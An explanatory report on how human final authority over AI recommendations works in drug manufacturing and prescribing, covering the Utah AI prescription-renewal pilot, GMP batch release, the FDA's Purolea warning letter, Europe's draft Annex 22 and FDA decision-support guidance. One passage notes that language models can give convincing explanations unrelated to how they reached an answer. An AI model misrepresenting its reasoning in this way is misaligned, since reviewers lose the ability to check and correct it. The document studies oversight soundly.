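# Human final authority over AI recommendations in drug manufacturing and patient care

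## What does it mean for a human to have the final decision?

Drug manufacturers and prescribers increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to recommend decisions that can harm patients if they are wrong. Software now checks injectable drugs for broken glass and recommends whether a patient should stay on a blood-pressure pill. Most rules still require a qualified person to make or approve such decisions. That person has final authority, meaning the power and duty to accept, change or reject an AI's recommendation before it takes effect. How much control they have in practice depends on which part of the decision they still make and what they can see when making it.

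### A vial and a prescription

Each glass vial or syringe of an injectable drug must be checked for cracks, stray particles and wrong fill levels. People can do this by eye, but a batch of a high-volume product can exceed 500,000 units, which makes manual inspection impractical, according to The Medicine Maker's *Enhancing Sterile Drug Quality with AI Driven Inspection*. Manufacturers therefore use cameras with rule-based software, which rejects many good units because it misidentifies glare as cracks and bubbles as particles. In Bioprocess Online's *Amgen's Deep Learning Approach To Vial Inspection* (2025), Jorge Delgado, a scientific director at the US drug company Amgen, cites estimates of up to 20%, and sometimes more, for these false rejections.

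Deep learning, a form of AI that learns patterns from examples, can tell these apart more reliably. Engineers photograph sound and defective vials under production conditions, label the pictures, and train a model on what is acceptable, what is a defect and what to ignore. *Applying Machine Learning to the Visual Inspection of Filled Injectable Drug Products* (2023) describes the aim as transferring human inspectors' judgment to a faster and more consistent machine. Syntegon, which builds inspection machines, reported that its AI raised particle detection by an average of 70% and cut false detections by an average of 60% at a single inspection station on one customer's production line. Delgado still wants human inspectors for small production runs and for some kinds of defect.

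The second decision comes from patient care. Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions through an AI chatbot called Doctronic, under a pilot for which the state waived some of its rules. The service costs $4 and covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes the steps. The patient confirms their identity and answers questions about prescriptions and medical history, while the software looks for a valid prescription in a national pharmacy database. If nothing seems wrong, the AI can renew the prescription and send it to a local pharmacy. Otherwise it refers the patient to a doctor at the company's telehealth service, a step called escalation.

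The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* allows Doctronic to extend a licensed provider's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Doctronic may not start a new drug, alter a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

### Levels of automation and parts of a decision

Engineers worked on the division of labor between people and computers long before modern AI. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Their ten levels of automation run from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. A US aviation design standard, the FAA's *Automation* (2003), contains a plainly worded version of the scale. Applied to a prescription renewal, it looks like this:

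| Level | What the system does | What happens to the renewal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The doctor reads the record and decides unaided |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The doctor picks from renew, refuse, change the dose or call the patient in |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The doctor picks between renewing and calling the patient in |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The software recommends renewal and the doctor writes it |
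| 5 | Acts once a person approves | The doctor clicks "approve" and the software sends the order |
| 6 | Gives a person limited time to veto, then acts | The order goes out in an hour unless the doctor stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then informs a person | The order goes out and the doctor gets a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs a person only on request | The doctor can look the order up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs a person only if the system finds it necessary | The doctor hears about the orders that the software flags |
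| 10 | Acts with no human intervention | The order goes out and no doctor hears of it |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for final authority. If the doctor is away from the desk, the renewal does not go through at level 5, but it does at level 6.

The FAA standard sets an even lower limit. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, it recommends that automation go no further than suggesting a preferred option (level 4), and it reserves higher levels for tasks with little uncertainty or risk. This is sensible advice, but the standard doesn't specify how much risk is too much. A cholesterol pill and a blood thinner might well fall on different sides of that threshold, and Utah's list includes both.

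A single scale also can't show that a machine may do one part of a decision completely and another part not at all. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can set a different level of automation for each.

On the vial line, machines can perform all four steps. Cameras photograph the vial, the model scores the pictures, a threshold turns the score into "accept" or "reject", and the machine diverts the rejects. People made much of the choice beforehand, when they set the threshold. If it is too strict, the plant throws away good vials, but if it is too loose, a cracked vial that is no longer sterile may reach a patient. The whole sequence also depends on the cameras because, as Delgado points out, a defective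 vial can look good in a picture taken from the wrong side.

In prescription renewals, the weak part is gathering information. The pharmacy database records which drugs a patient has collected. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), it does not reliably hold kidney tests, blood-pressure readings, new diagnoses or the hospital discharge note in which another doctor stopped the drug, all of which a full medical record may contain. The Office responds that the list of eligible drugs excludes those that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is not entirely convincing, because Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) names two drugs on the list, levothyroxine for the thyroid and sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure, that need blood tests for safe use. The same article quotes researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, who point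 out that rules cannot escalate a case based on data the system does not have.

A physician who reviews the AI's recommendation has the same difficulty if the screen shows only the information the AI collected. The physician makes the choice, but the software has already determined what information it is based on.

### In the loop, on the loop, autonomous

Regulators and engineers mostly use broader categories than the ten levels. In a human-in-the-loop design, a person must act on each AI output before it takes effect. In the first phase of the Utah pilot, for example, a licensed physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For vials, an inspector would have to confirm the model's result for each one. At five seconds a vial, a batch of 500,000 would take one inspector nearly 700 hours. A plant could save time by having inspectors recheck only the rejects, but then no one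 would check the vials the model passes, including any cracked ones it missed.

In a human-on-the-loop design, the AI acts while a person monitors it and can intervene. An operator might watch the share of vials that the machine rejects and stop the line if it jumps. The pilot's second phase comes close to this design because the AI sends the renewal first and physicians review the decision afterward. Their review may come too late to keep one patient from getting the wrong tablets, but it can still lead the company to correct the system before the next patient is affected.

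Autonomous operation means the AI's output takes effect without a person approving that case. In the pilot's planned third phase, the AI renews prescriptions by itself and calls in a clinician only when its own rules require it. A vial line is autonomous when the machine accepts and rejects vials at full speed and engineers only check its performance from time to time. The term overlaps with the previous one, because someone can monitor a line on which nobody approves individual vials.

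Whether a person has the final decision also depends on whether the case is a single vial or a whole batch. A production line can be autonomous for each vial in a factory where a person still decides on the batch. That later decision, batch release, determines whether the manufacturer may sell or supply the batch. *Human-in-the-Loop AI Use in Ongoing Process Verification in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Romero-Obon, Rouaz-El-Hajoui and colleagues, 2025) describes a "supervisory mode", common in batch release, in which AI recommends and a person makes the final decision. The paper distinguishes this mode from joint analysis by people and AI, and from override, in which a person rejects or changes what the AI produced.

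Drugs are manufactured in batches, but prescriptions are filled individually, and the pharmacist is the last professional to handle each one. In Utah, pharmacists can send any AI renewal back to a Doctronic physician, according to Healthesystems, a US pharmacy benefits company.

### Approving, stopping and answering for the result

People who insist that a human must have the final decision may mean that someone approves each case, that someone can stop the system, or that someone is accountable for the result. One person can hold all three roles, but in the Utah pilot they are split among different people.

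In the first phase, the company's physicians approve or refuse each renewal put before them. How much protection this gives depends on how carefully they check, and people reviewing machine output are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept it without enough scrutiny. Ordinary practice is not a demanding standard for comparison. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes refill requests piling up in a queue until a covering clinician approves them with limited attention to recent tests, although it concedes that there is little national data on how thorough these reviews are.

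None of those physicians can halt the program by refusing a renewal. The state office can require changes to the program but doesn't approve prescriptions. Utah's medical licensing board had neither power, even though the pilot most directly affects its profession. Its head told ABC News that the board learned of the launch from the news. Eleven members wrote to the state in March 2026 calling for a halt, but the program continued. The same powers can be separate on a factory floor, where an operator may be free to stop the line at any moment but have no say in whether the batch is sold.

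When a patient is harmed, it may be easier to tell who is responsible if a physician made the decision. If a physician wrongly renews a drug, the patient can identify a named clinician with a license, a licensing board and a malpractice insurer. Nonalgorithmic reports, citing the *JAMA Internal Medicine* article, that several parties share responsibility for an automated renewal. They are the company that built the software, the physician it hired to check a previous set of renewals, the pharmacy, the state office, and the patient, who agreed to the terms of service. Those terms said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot. Patients do have recourse,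 because the company carries malpractice insurance and its agreement with the state preserves their legal remedies, but they may have trouble finding out whom to pursue.

In the European Union, a named individual, the Qualified Person, must certify each batch of a drug before release. By signing, that person both approves the batch and takes personal responsibility for it.

### What people approve in advance

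Humans can give approval in advance rather than case by case. Much of medical regulation consists of such approvals, given to a product, a factory process or a machine.

Good manufacturing practice, or GMP, is the set of binding quality rules for making medicines. The American version is called CGMP, with a "c" for "current". GMP covers premises, equipment, records, staff training and testing. A factory cannot ensure safety through testing alone, because a sterility test uses up the vial. The rules therefore govern how the factory works as well as what it produces.

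Under GMP, a manufacturer must validate its important systems and processes by documenting evidence that each one does what its intended use requires. The intended use is the documented task, inputs and limits for which the manufacturer tests a system and permits its use. For the vial model, this might be detecting listed defects in one clear solution, in one type of vial, under the lighting of one line. Good results in those tests would not show that the model works on a cloudy solution. The European Union and PIC/S draft *Annex 22* applies the same idea to AI, and would make an expert in the process responsible for the description of intended use before testing starts.

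Medicines need approval before they go on sale. A company tests a new drug in the laboratory and in animals, then in clinical trials with people, and submits the results along with details of how it will make the drug. The regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, weighs the drug's benefits against its risks for a stated use. In the EU, the European Commission grants most approvals of new drugs on the advice of the European Medicines Agency.

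Medical devices, which can include software, face more scrutiny the riskier they are. In the United States, many moderate-risk devices can be sold once the maker shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already sold there, while most high-risk devices need their own evidence of safety and effectiveness. In Europe, independent organizations called notified bodies assess all but the lowest-risk devices.

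In the United States, the federal government traditionally regulates medical technology, and the states oversee medical professionals. An AI that renews prescriptions doesn't fit neatly into either category. Doctronic's executives regard their product as part of the practice of medicine, which would put it under state oversight. Some experts told ABC News that it had moved into an area the FDA regulates, and the executives would not say whether they had sought the agency's permission.

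Other machines have been through the federal process and already act without human approval. An automated insulin delivery system reads a glucose sensor under the skin of a person with diabetes, calculates how much insulin the body needs, and adjusts a pump every few minutes. The FDA approved the first such system in 2016. Many versions still rely on the user to enter meals, but no doctor or patient approves each adjustment. Requiring approval would prevent the system from adjusting insulin while the user sleeps.

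Pharmacists can already dispense some refills without the prescriber's authorization. Utah allows this in an emergency if the pharmacist has the patient's current, non-controlled medicine on file, and most other states have similar provisions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites this as a precedent for the AI pilot but admits that it is imperfect, because the pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may remember the history. Medicine has therefore already accepted machines that act alone and renewals that no doctor sees. The remaining dispute is over which decisions need a person's judgment every time, and which a regulator can safely settle in advance by approving the system that makes them.

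## Who must approve AI output in drug manufacturing?

Drug manufacturers already validate their equipment and procedures before using them, and someone must still approve each batch before it goes on sale. In the United States, a department of the firm called the quality unit approves the batch, while in the European Union a named individual called the Qualified Person does. Neither rule mentions AI, so regulators must work out what each one requires when software drafts a procedure or accepts or rejects a vial.

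### The quality unit and the Qualified Person

In the United States, eCFR's *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit* (21 CFR 211.22) requires every drug manufacturer to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, containers, labels, half-finished materials and finished drugs, including drugs that another company makes for the manufacturer under contract. The unit also reviews production records to make sure that there were no errors or that the firm fully investigated any that occurred. eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review* requires the unit to approve all production and control records, including those for packaging and labeling.

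Paragraph (c) matters most for AI that writes documents, because it makes the unit responsible for approving or rejecting every procedure and specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. A specification lists the limits that a material or product must meet, such as how much active ingredient a tablet may contain. A wrong limit can let through more bad product than an inspector who misses one cracked vial, because the laboratory will test every batch against that limit and may pass bad ones for years.

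The regulation does not state that the unit must consist of people. Its authors presumably saw no need to.

European law places more of the responsibility on an individual. Article 51 of the European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) makes the Qualified Person responsible for ensuring that the manufacturer made and checked each batch in line with the law and the drug's marketing authorization, the license to sell it. The Qualified Person must certify this for every batch in a register, which must remain available to the authorities for at least five years. An imported drug normally also needs a full laboratory analysis inside the EU, unless the EU has a suitable arrangement with the exporting country.

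The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), the GMP guideline on batch release, requires a batch to stay at the factory or travel under quarantine to an approved site until the Qualified Person certifies it. The person who certifies it needs detailed knowledge of the steps they are taking responsibility for. However, they must personally check only that the manufacturing license permits the certification, that they have met any extra national requirements, and that the entry is in the register. They may delegate another 21 points to trained staff or third parties, including whether the test results meet the specification, whether the records are complete and whether the processes remain validated. The Commission accepts that Qualified Persons "will need to rely on the pharmaceutical quality system", provided they have continuing assurance that this reliance is well founded.

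A Qualified Person already relies on other people for nearly all the work behind the signature. Relying on a validated model for some of it, such as one that searches batch records for missing entries, would be a small change. But the annex mentions only trained staff and third parties as delegates, so a person would still have to be responsible for the model's output, and the Qualified Person would still have to sign.

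The Qualified Person's judgment matters most when something has gone wrong. If a batch departed unexpectedly from the approved process but still meets its specifications, the Qualified Person may certify it after an investigation and a risk assessment that finds a negligible effect on quality, safety and efficacy. Test results cannot settle whether the effect is negligible, because the batch has already passed its tests.

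The EU is replacing the 2001 directive as part of a wider reform of its drug laws, according to *EU Pharma Package*, which was published when the final texts came out. Final approval followed in late 2026, and the European Medicines Agency's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation* gives a transition period until 2028. The reform keeps the role of Qualified Person. The conditions for qualifying move to an annex of the new directive but are not much easier to meet, according to *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation*.

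### The Purolea warning letter

The FDA applied the American rule to AI in a warning letter of April 2, 2026, to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. FDA investigators had inspected its plant the previous October. According to the letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the firm told them that it used AI agents, software that carries out tasks with some independence, to help it comply with FDA regulations. The agents had created its drug specifications, its procedures, and its master production or control records, the standard instructions staff follow for every batch.

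The firm had not reviewed these documents for accuracy and compliance with the GMP rules. Paragraph (c) of the regulation already makes the quality unit responsible for procedures and specifications, so the FDA treated this as a violation without needing a new rule about AI.

The investigators also found that Purolea had distributed drugs without first validating its manufacturing process. When they pointed this out, the firm said it had not known of the requirement because the AI agent it used had "never told" it.

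This failure is harder to fix through more review than the problem of unreviewed documents. Reviewers can find errors in a document, but Purolea had no validation plan to check because the agent had not produced one. Only a reviewer who had learned the GMP rules from another source would have noticed that the plan was missing.

Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time the FDA wrote to it. The FDA said that if the company resumes production and uses AI for GMP work, someone authorized to act for the quality unit must review and approve "any output or recommendations" from an AI agent.

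AI was only a small part of the plant's problems. The investigators saw insects, filth, leaves and clutter in several areas, and a loading door that opened the manufacturing area directly to the outdoors. The firm released its products without testing them for microbes and had not properly tested its ingredients, including some at high risk of a type of contamination that has caused fatal poisonings. The quality unit had not ensured that anyone reviewed batch records before release. The firm was also selling two products, for shingles and genital herpes, that the FDA considers unapproved new drugs. Some of the firm's drugs were still on the market and within their expiry dates, so the FDA asked how the firm would verify that they met their specifications. It also advised the firm to hire a qualified consultant and have the whole operation audited before resuming GMP work.

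A plant in this condition would probably have received a warning letter even if its owner had written every procedure without AI, so the case is weak evidence of how AI affects a competent manufacturer. The case is useful as a sign of how the FDA interprets its own regulation.

### How much review the FDA expects

FDA officials had taken a similar position before the letter. In January 2026, Tina Kiang, director of the division of regulations and guidance in the agency's Office of Pharmaceutical Quality, told a conference in Washington that AI is a tool and "does not make decisions for anybody". *FDA official offers tips on leveraging AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that she compared it to any other software, though very intelligent. Manufacturers should validate a model for its place in the process and keep the records for inspectors. They should have more evidence when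 the model has more influence and a mistake would be more serious. The quality unit controls how a firm uses AI and what it does with the output.

Michael Davis, the acting director of the FDA's drug center, went further after the Purolea letter. He accepted AI as a legitimate aid but said that its output must be "reviewed and cleared and authorized by an expert human representative" of the quality unit before anyone can act on it, according to Health Law Advisor, a blog of the law firm Epstein Becker Green. The FDA will treat over-reliance on AI as a GMP violation.

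These two positions are compatible in principle, but they could lead to factories that operate very differently. A quality unit could satisfy Kiang by approving a procedure under which a machine accepts and rejects vials on its own, and then reviewing the batch record. If Davis's words covered the vial machine, a person would have to clear the result for every vial. He almost certainly did not mean that. He was speaking of AI agents and of document creation and GMP activities, as the FDA was in its letter. But "GMP activities" covers nearly everything that happens in a drug plant, and the letter does not define an AI agent.

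A related problem is how thorough the review has to be. Lawyers at Health Law Advisor think that a standard requiring less review of more reliable, validated tools could encourage innovation. Without one, they expect quality staff to be reluctant to cut back on checking, since those staff could be held responsible for a violation. That seems right. Whether so much checking is worthwhile is a separate dispute, and cautious employees have reason to keep checking in the meantime.

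The lawyers also consider whether the FDA might assess AI tools itself, which would spare each manufacturer from validating the same product separately. In a rare precedent, the FDA licenses some of the reagents that drug makers use to detect bacterial toxins. The lawyers think a voluntary program is more likely than a requirement.

### What Europe's draft would allow

European regulators have drafted detailed rules on which AI a manufacturer may use and what a person must do alongside it. EMA's working group of GMP inspectors wrote the draft, Annex 22, with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international body of medicines inspectorates. The draft went out for comment in July 2025, along with revised texts on documentation and computerized systems (PIC/S, *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4 on Documentation*, 2025). The three texts are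 meant to work together (European Commission, *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*). The draft also matters outside Europe, because companies that export medicines to the EU must meet EU GMP rules. The FDA and the British regulator took part as observers (Drapeau, *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, 2026).

The draft covers critical GMP applications, meaning uses that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these, PIC/S and the EU would permit only models that are both static and deterministic. A static model does not learn during use, so the model on the line in December is the same one its developers tested in March. A deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input, so the vial model would give the same photograph the same score each time.

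Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, usually fail the second condition because they choose each word partly at random. Under the draft, they and other generative AI "should not be used in critical GMP applications". Manufacturers could use them for less critical work as long as qualified staff are always responsible for making sure the output suits its purpose, which the draft calls human-in-the-loop.

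It is unclear which side of this line Purolea's documents would fall on. Specifications clearly affect product quality, which suggests that a language model is not allowed to write them. But if a qualified person checks and approves each specification before use, the model's effect on quality is arguably indirect. The FDA would allow AI to help write specifications if the quality unit clears the result, but a European manufacturer with the same plan could not be sure it was allowed.

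Most of the draft concerns testing. The manufacturer has to keep its test data away from the people who train the model, so that training on the test answers cannot inflate the results. During testing, the system should record which features led to each result, for instance by marking the part of an image that led the model to reject a vial. Someone then reviews those features before approving the test. The review could show, for example, that the model correctly rejected a vial but based the result on a reflection on the conveyor belt.

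Clause 4.3, headed "No decrease", requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer has to know how well that process performs. This is fairly easy to measure for vial inspection. If a plant slips 100 cracked vials into its inspectors' trays and they catch 85, the model would have to catch at least 85 of 100 too. Performance is much harder to measure for a task like judging how serious a production problem is, where experts may disagree about the right answer. Drapeau thinks most organizations have never measured the error rate of the people they want to replace, and calls that rate "a baseline almost nobody has".

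This clause is demanding but sensible. A company that doesn't know how often its staff make mistakes has no basis for claiming that AI would make fewer, or that keeping a person in charge is safer.

Clause 9.2 covers low-confidence results. Many models produce a confidence score with each result, and the manufacturer should set a threshold so that the model gives a result only when that is suitable. If confidence is very low, the manufacturer should consider having the model mark the case "undecided". PIC/S and the EU recommend only that manufacturers consider this step, and they do not specify who should then decide. In practice a person presumably would, which makes this a form of escalation. It works only if the score is low when the model is likely to be wrong. A model can also give a wrong result with high confidence when the input is unlike anything in its training data, so the draft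 separately requires manufacturers to monitor whether the inputs still match the intended use.

### Less testing of the model, more monitoring of the person

Two other clauses set out what a human reviewer must do when a model contributes to a person's decision and the manufacturer has put less effort into testing the model. Under clause 3.3, the description of the model's intended use must include the operator's responsibility, and the manufacturer must monitor the operator's training and consistency "like any other manual process". Under clause 10.5, the manufacturer should also keep records of the review. Depending on how critical the process is and how well the manufacturer has tested the model, the reviewer may have to check every output according to a procedure.

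Sachin Bhandari, a compliance adviser, writes in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* that a manufacturer can test an AI model less if it documents and monitors the role of the person overseeing the model.

Imagine two plants that buy the same AI model for inspecting vials. One has a large collection of defective vials, tests the model on every type of defect, and shows that it does better than the inspectors. The other makes a new product and has only a handful of cracked vials to test with, so an inspector confirms each of the model's recommendations. The second plant does less testing, but it must define the inspector's responsibilities in writing, keep records of the reviews, and show that the inspector's decisions are consistent across days and shifts.

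The two clauses require none of this from the first plant. On this reading, the draft does not require a person to approve each output, even in critical uses, as long as the model is static, deterministic and thoroughly tested. That requirement is much narrower than the one in the Purolea letter, which covers "any output". The Qualified Person would still certify the batch, but no one would have to look at the individual vials.

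The draft does not specify how much testing a manufacturer may skip if it adds a second reviewer, or how much testing is enough to drop the reviewer altogether. Inspectors would have to decide that plant by plant.

Bhandari considers the human part harder than the software part, because most teams have far more experience testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently. He gives an example from his own work, in which a European drug company had built an AI tool to classify deviations (departures from an approved procedure or standard). The tool read a description of the incident, asked the person reporting it a few questions and proposed a risk level. The quality team approved every classification, and each one looked reasonable.

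Then the company compared several months of results by site. At one site, the tool had rated every deviation medium or low, though some should have been rated high. Its training data came from a factory that made sterile products, whereas this site did packaging. When the tool did not find words from that data, such as "sterile", it gave a low score, or medium at best.

The company already had a person check every output, which clause 10.5 treats as the strictest kind of review, but these checks missed the error. Comparing many outputs at once exposed it. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it was not trained on. This is one adviser's account of one unnamed client, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. It does show that a person can approve every output without the process being under control.

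Drapeau suggests that companies monitor reviewers by testing whether each one can catch specific failures, such as an invented reference or an altered fact, under realistic time pressure, rather than by certifying that they understand AI risk. The result would hold only for that person, using that version of that system for that task, so the company would have to reassess the reviewer whenever the vendor updates the model. This would be a lot of work if the vendor updates the tool every few weeks, though a company arguably shouldn't use such a tool for critical decisions anyway.

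### Industry's objections to the ban

The consultation closed in October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, according to notes of a meeting with industry the following February (EMA, 2026). At the meeting, industry associations asked for a more flexible approach that could allow generative AI and large language models even in critical uses, if backed by a robust framework for managing the risks. They also wanted practical help such as templates, checklists and examples. The regulators replied that they had no position yet on these points, and warned that very detailed rules may not be feasible because much depends on context.

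Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' working group, gave a fuller account in an interview with O'Connell (2026), *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*. The comments favored rules based on what a model is used for and how much harm it could do. The drafting group would have to decide whether it could adopt that approach and move away from distinguishing between deterministic and probabilistic models. Many respondents also wanted a separate section on training data and bias.

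The objection has some force. A deterministic model can be consistently wrong, and one that misses a hairline crack will miss it again whenever it sees the same picture. Drug makers also have long experience with variable processes. Drapeau's example is a potency test that uses living cells, whose results vary between runs. Manufacturers control this variation by setting limits on it and monitoring it. People vary even more, and under GMP manufacturers manage that with training, procedures and assigned responsibilities.

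Drapeau, who thinks the ban may not survive, lists several difficulties with language models besides randomness. A manufacturer that rents a model from a vendor may not know when the vendor changes it. A model can give a convincing explanation of its answer that has little to do with how it produced the answer. It can also be fluent and wrong with no drop in its confidence, which would defeat the "undecided" label in clause 9.2. A manufacturer also cannot inspect the huge amount of text the model was trained on, so it cannot prove that its test cases were not included.

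He may be too pessimistic about the last of these. The draft allows a manufacturer to collect test data after training has finished, and a model frozen in June cannot have been trained on a deviation that happened in November. Running a fixed copy of a model on the company's own computers would also prevent unannounced changes. The false explanations and misplaced confidence are harder to deal with because they come from the model itself, not from how a company buys or tests it.

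Drapeau observes that the draft also never mentions AI agents, although vendors are selling them to drug makers. An agent built on a language model would presumably count as generative AI, so the ban on critical uses would cover it.

### The questions EMA put to experts

EMA held a workshop on the ban on June 30 and July 1, 2026. The first day was open, and the second was a closed session for the drafting group. The EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists the questions the agency sent experts beforehand. Many concern guardrails, the controls around a model that block, flag or contain bad output. EMA asked how reliably guardrails can catch fabricated data and wrong recommendations, and how a case should reach a person in time when they fail. It also asked for evidence that guardrails work and for ways a manufacturer could keep them effective after the model is retrained or updated.

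EMA asked what level and form of human review a manufacturer still needs once guardrails are in place, and whether that review is enough to ensure accuracy, traceability and accountability. These questions go beyond the 2025 draft, which treats human review mainly as a way to compensate for limited testing.

The agency also asked whether there are critical decisions for which "no combination of guardrails and oversight would be sufficient." It asked too whether the guardrails for some uses might take so much effort that a manufacturer would do better not to use generative AI at all. If there are such critical decisions, regulators would need to list them, and batch certification would be an obvious candidate. If there are none, the ban in the draft is hard to justify as a permanent rule, though it could still be right for now.

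The answers deserve some caution because the companies that want to use these models were to speak first, through their industry associations, on where the models should not be used. The EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers from three such associations as presenters for all six topics on the open day, including the one on limits. EMA had also invited academics and other regulators.

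### Where the rules stand

The ban is still a proposal. In February, EMA expected to publish the final Annex 22 by the end of 2026. By June, the date had slipped to early 2027, according to the *Final Minutes* (2026) of EMA's data steering group. The group also wanted the annex to fit with forthcoming, more general guidance on good machine learning practice. In August, Drapeau reported that the inspectors planned to send a final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of the year and that EMA still expected a report from the workshop. On November 4, Pharmaceutical Online still described the annex as a consultation draft whose wording might change.

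The EU's proposed Biotech Act would require EMA to write AI guidance for every stage of a medicine's life, including manufacturing. The agency intends to start before the law passes.

In the United States, the FDA's drug center updated its list of guidance planned for the year in July. *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the list now includes a supplement on software assurance for AI-based systems in manufacturing, meaning how a manufacturer establishes that such software is fit for its purpose. The center is not obliged to follow the list. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported the same month that high-level departures had made it uncertain how quickly the agency's AI plans would advance. For now, American manufacturers have to work from the existing regulation, the Purolea letter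 and officials' remarks, none of which specify how closely a person must review AI-written material before approving it.

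## Who must decide when AI is used in patient care?

Authority over patient care comes from separate bodies of law, and hospitals have no quality unit that approves every decision before it reaches a patient. Device law covers the software, licensing law covers the people who treat patients, and insurance law covers some decisions about paying for care. After an injury, courts decide who must pay compensation. These laws require human judgment at different points, and some don't require a person to approve individual cases.

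### When software counts as a medical device

In the United States, whether the FDA regulates a piece of clinical software depends partly on whether a professional can check its advice. Clinical decision support software ranges from allergy warnings to suggested treatment plans. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some of this software from the legal definition of a medical device, so makers can sell that software without the FDA's permission.

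The software must meet four conditions, which the agency interprets in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

1. It does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory test instruments, or patterns from sensors.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and published guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
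4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

Under the first condition, software that reads X-rays is a device, even if it explains its results well. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor is a pattern. The third condition excludes software that advises patients directly. The FDA defines a health professional as an individual licensed, registered or certified by a state or other authority, so another AI could not be the reviewer.

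The fourth condition comes closest to a requirement for human final authority. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by identifying the information the software needs, explaining its method in plain language, and describing the data and studies behind it. The software should also show the professional what is missing or unexpected in a patient's record. In one example from the guidance, a program lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease, shows the doctor which practice guidelines it used and how the patient matches them, and flags any expected information missing from the record.

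This condition applies to how the software is designed and presented. It doesn't require a developer to show that doctors read the explanation. The FDA says some developers may need to test whether users can review the recommendations properly. But at a town hall in March 2026, an official said the agency had no specific recommendations on what kind of testing would show this, according to the transcript, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026).

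The same official said software built on a large language model can qualify if it sufficiently enables independent review. That may be difficult if the model's explanation has little to do with how it reached its answer. A doctor could still check the recommendation against a cited guideline and the patient's record.

Professionals also need time to review the basis of the software's advice. The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth condition, because the user is unlikely to have that time. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is therefore a device. So is software that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours, although a program that estimates longer-term risk from similar information may not be regulated. However, officials said at the FDA town hall that some software predicting harm within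 24 hours could still meet the condition.

The FDA bases this partly on automation bias, which can lead a doctor to follow bad advice from software or fail to act because the software gave no prompt. The agency believes that urgency makes both errors more likely. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) criticizes the agency for supporting this with only a 2004 aerospace conference paper, and points out that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work. That evidence is thin, but the agency's argument about time is reasonable even without an experiment, because a doctor with two minutes to treat a stroke cannot also read a validation study.

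Under this test, a doctor's opportunity to review the advice partly replaces the regulator's review of the software. Europe's draft Annex 22 for drug factories would similarly allow less testing of the model in exchange for more human review. However, it would require the manufacturer to monitor its reviewers' consistency, while the American exemption includes no such duty.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

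The FDA revised its 2022 guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued it on January 29. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions that were not in the statute.

The biggest change is for software that recommends a single course of action. In 2022 the FDA treated such software as a device because it did not offer the professional a list of options. Now the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Under this policy, a program could recommend a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics. If it also analyzed spectroscopy data to diagnose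 the infection, the FDA would still regulate it.

Cooley describes this as allowing software with a single recommendation to be "non-device". FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) explains more precisely that such software still fails the third condition, but the FDA is choosing not to enforce the consequences. FDA officials confirmed this at the town hall. Developers therefore have less security than the statutory exemption would give them, because the FDA can change its enforcement policy without an act of Congress.

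The National Law Review points out that the guidance doesn't explain how the FDA will judge whether a recommendation is the only appropriate one. This could be a serious gap. Several antibiotics may suit the same infection, and a developer who wants to avoid regulation has a reason to conclude that only one does.

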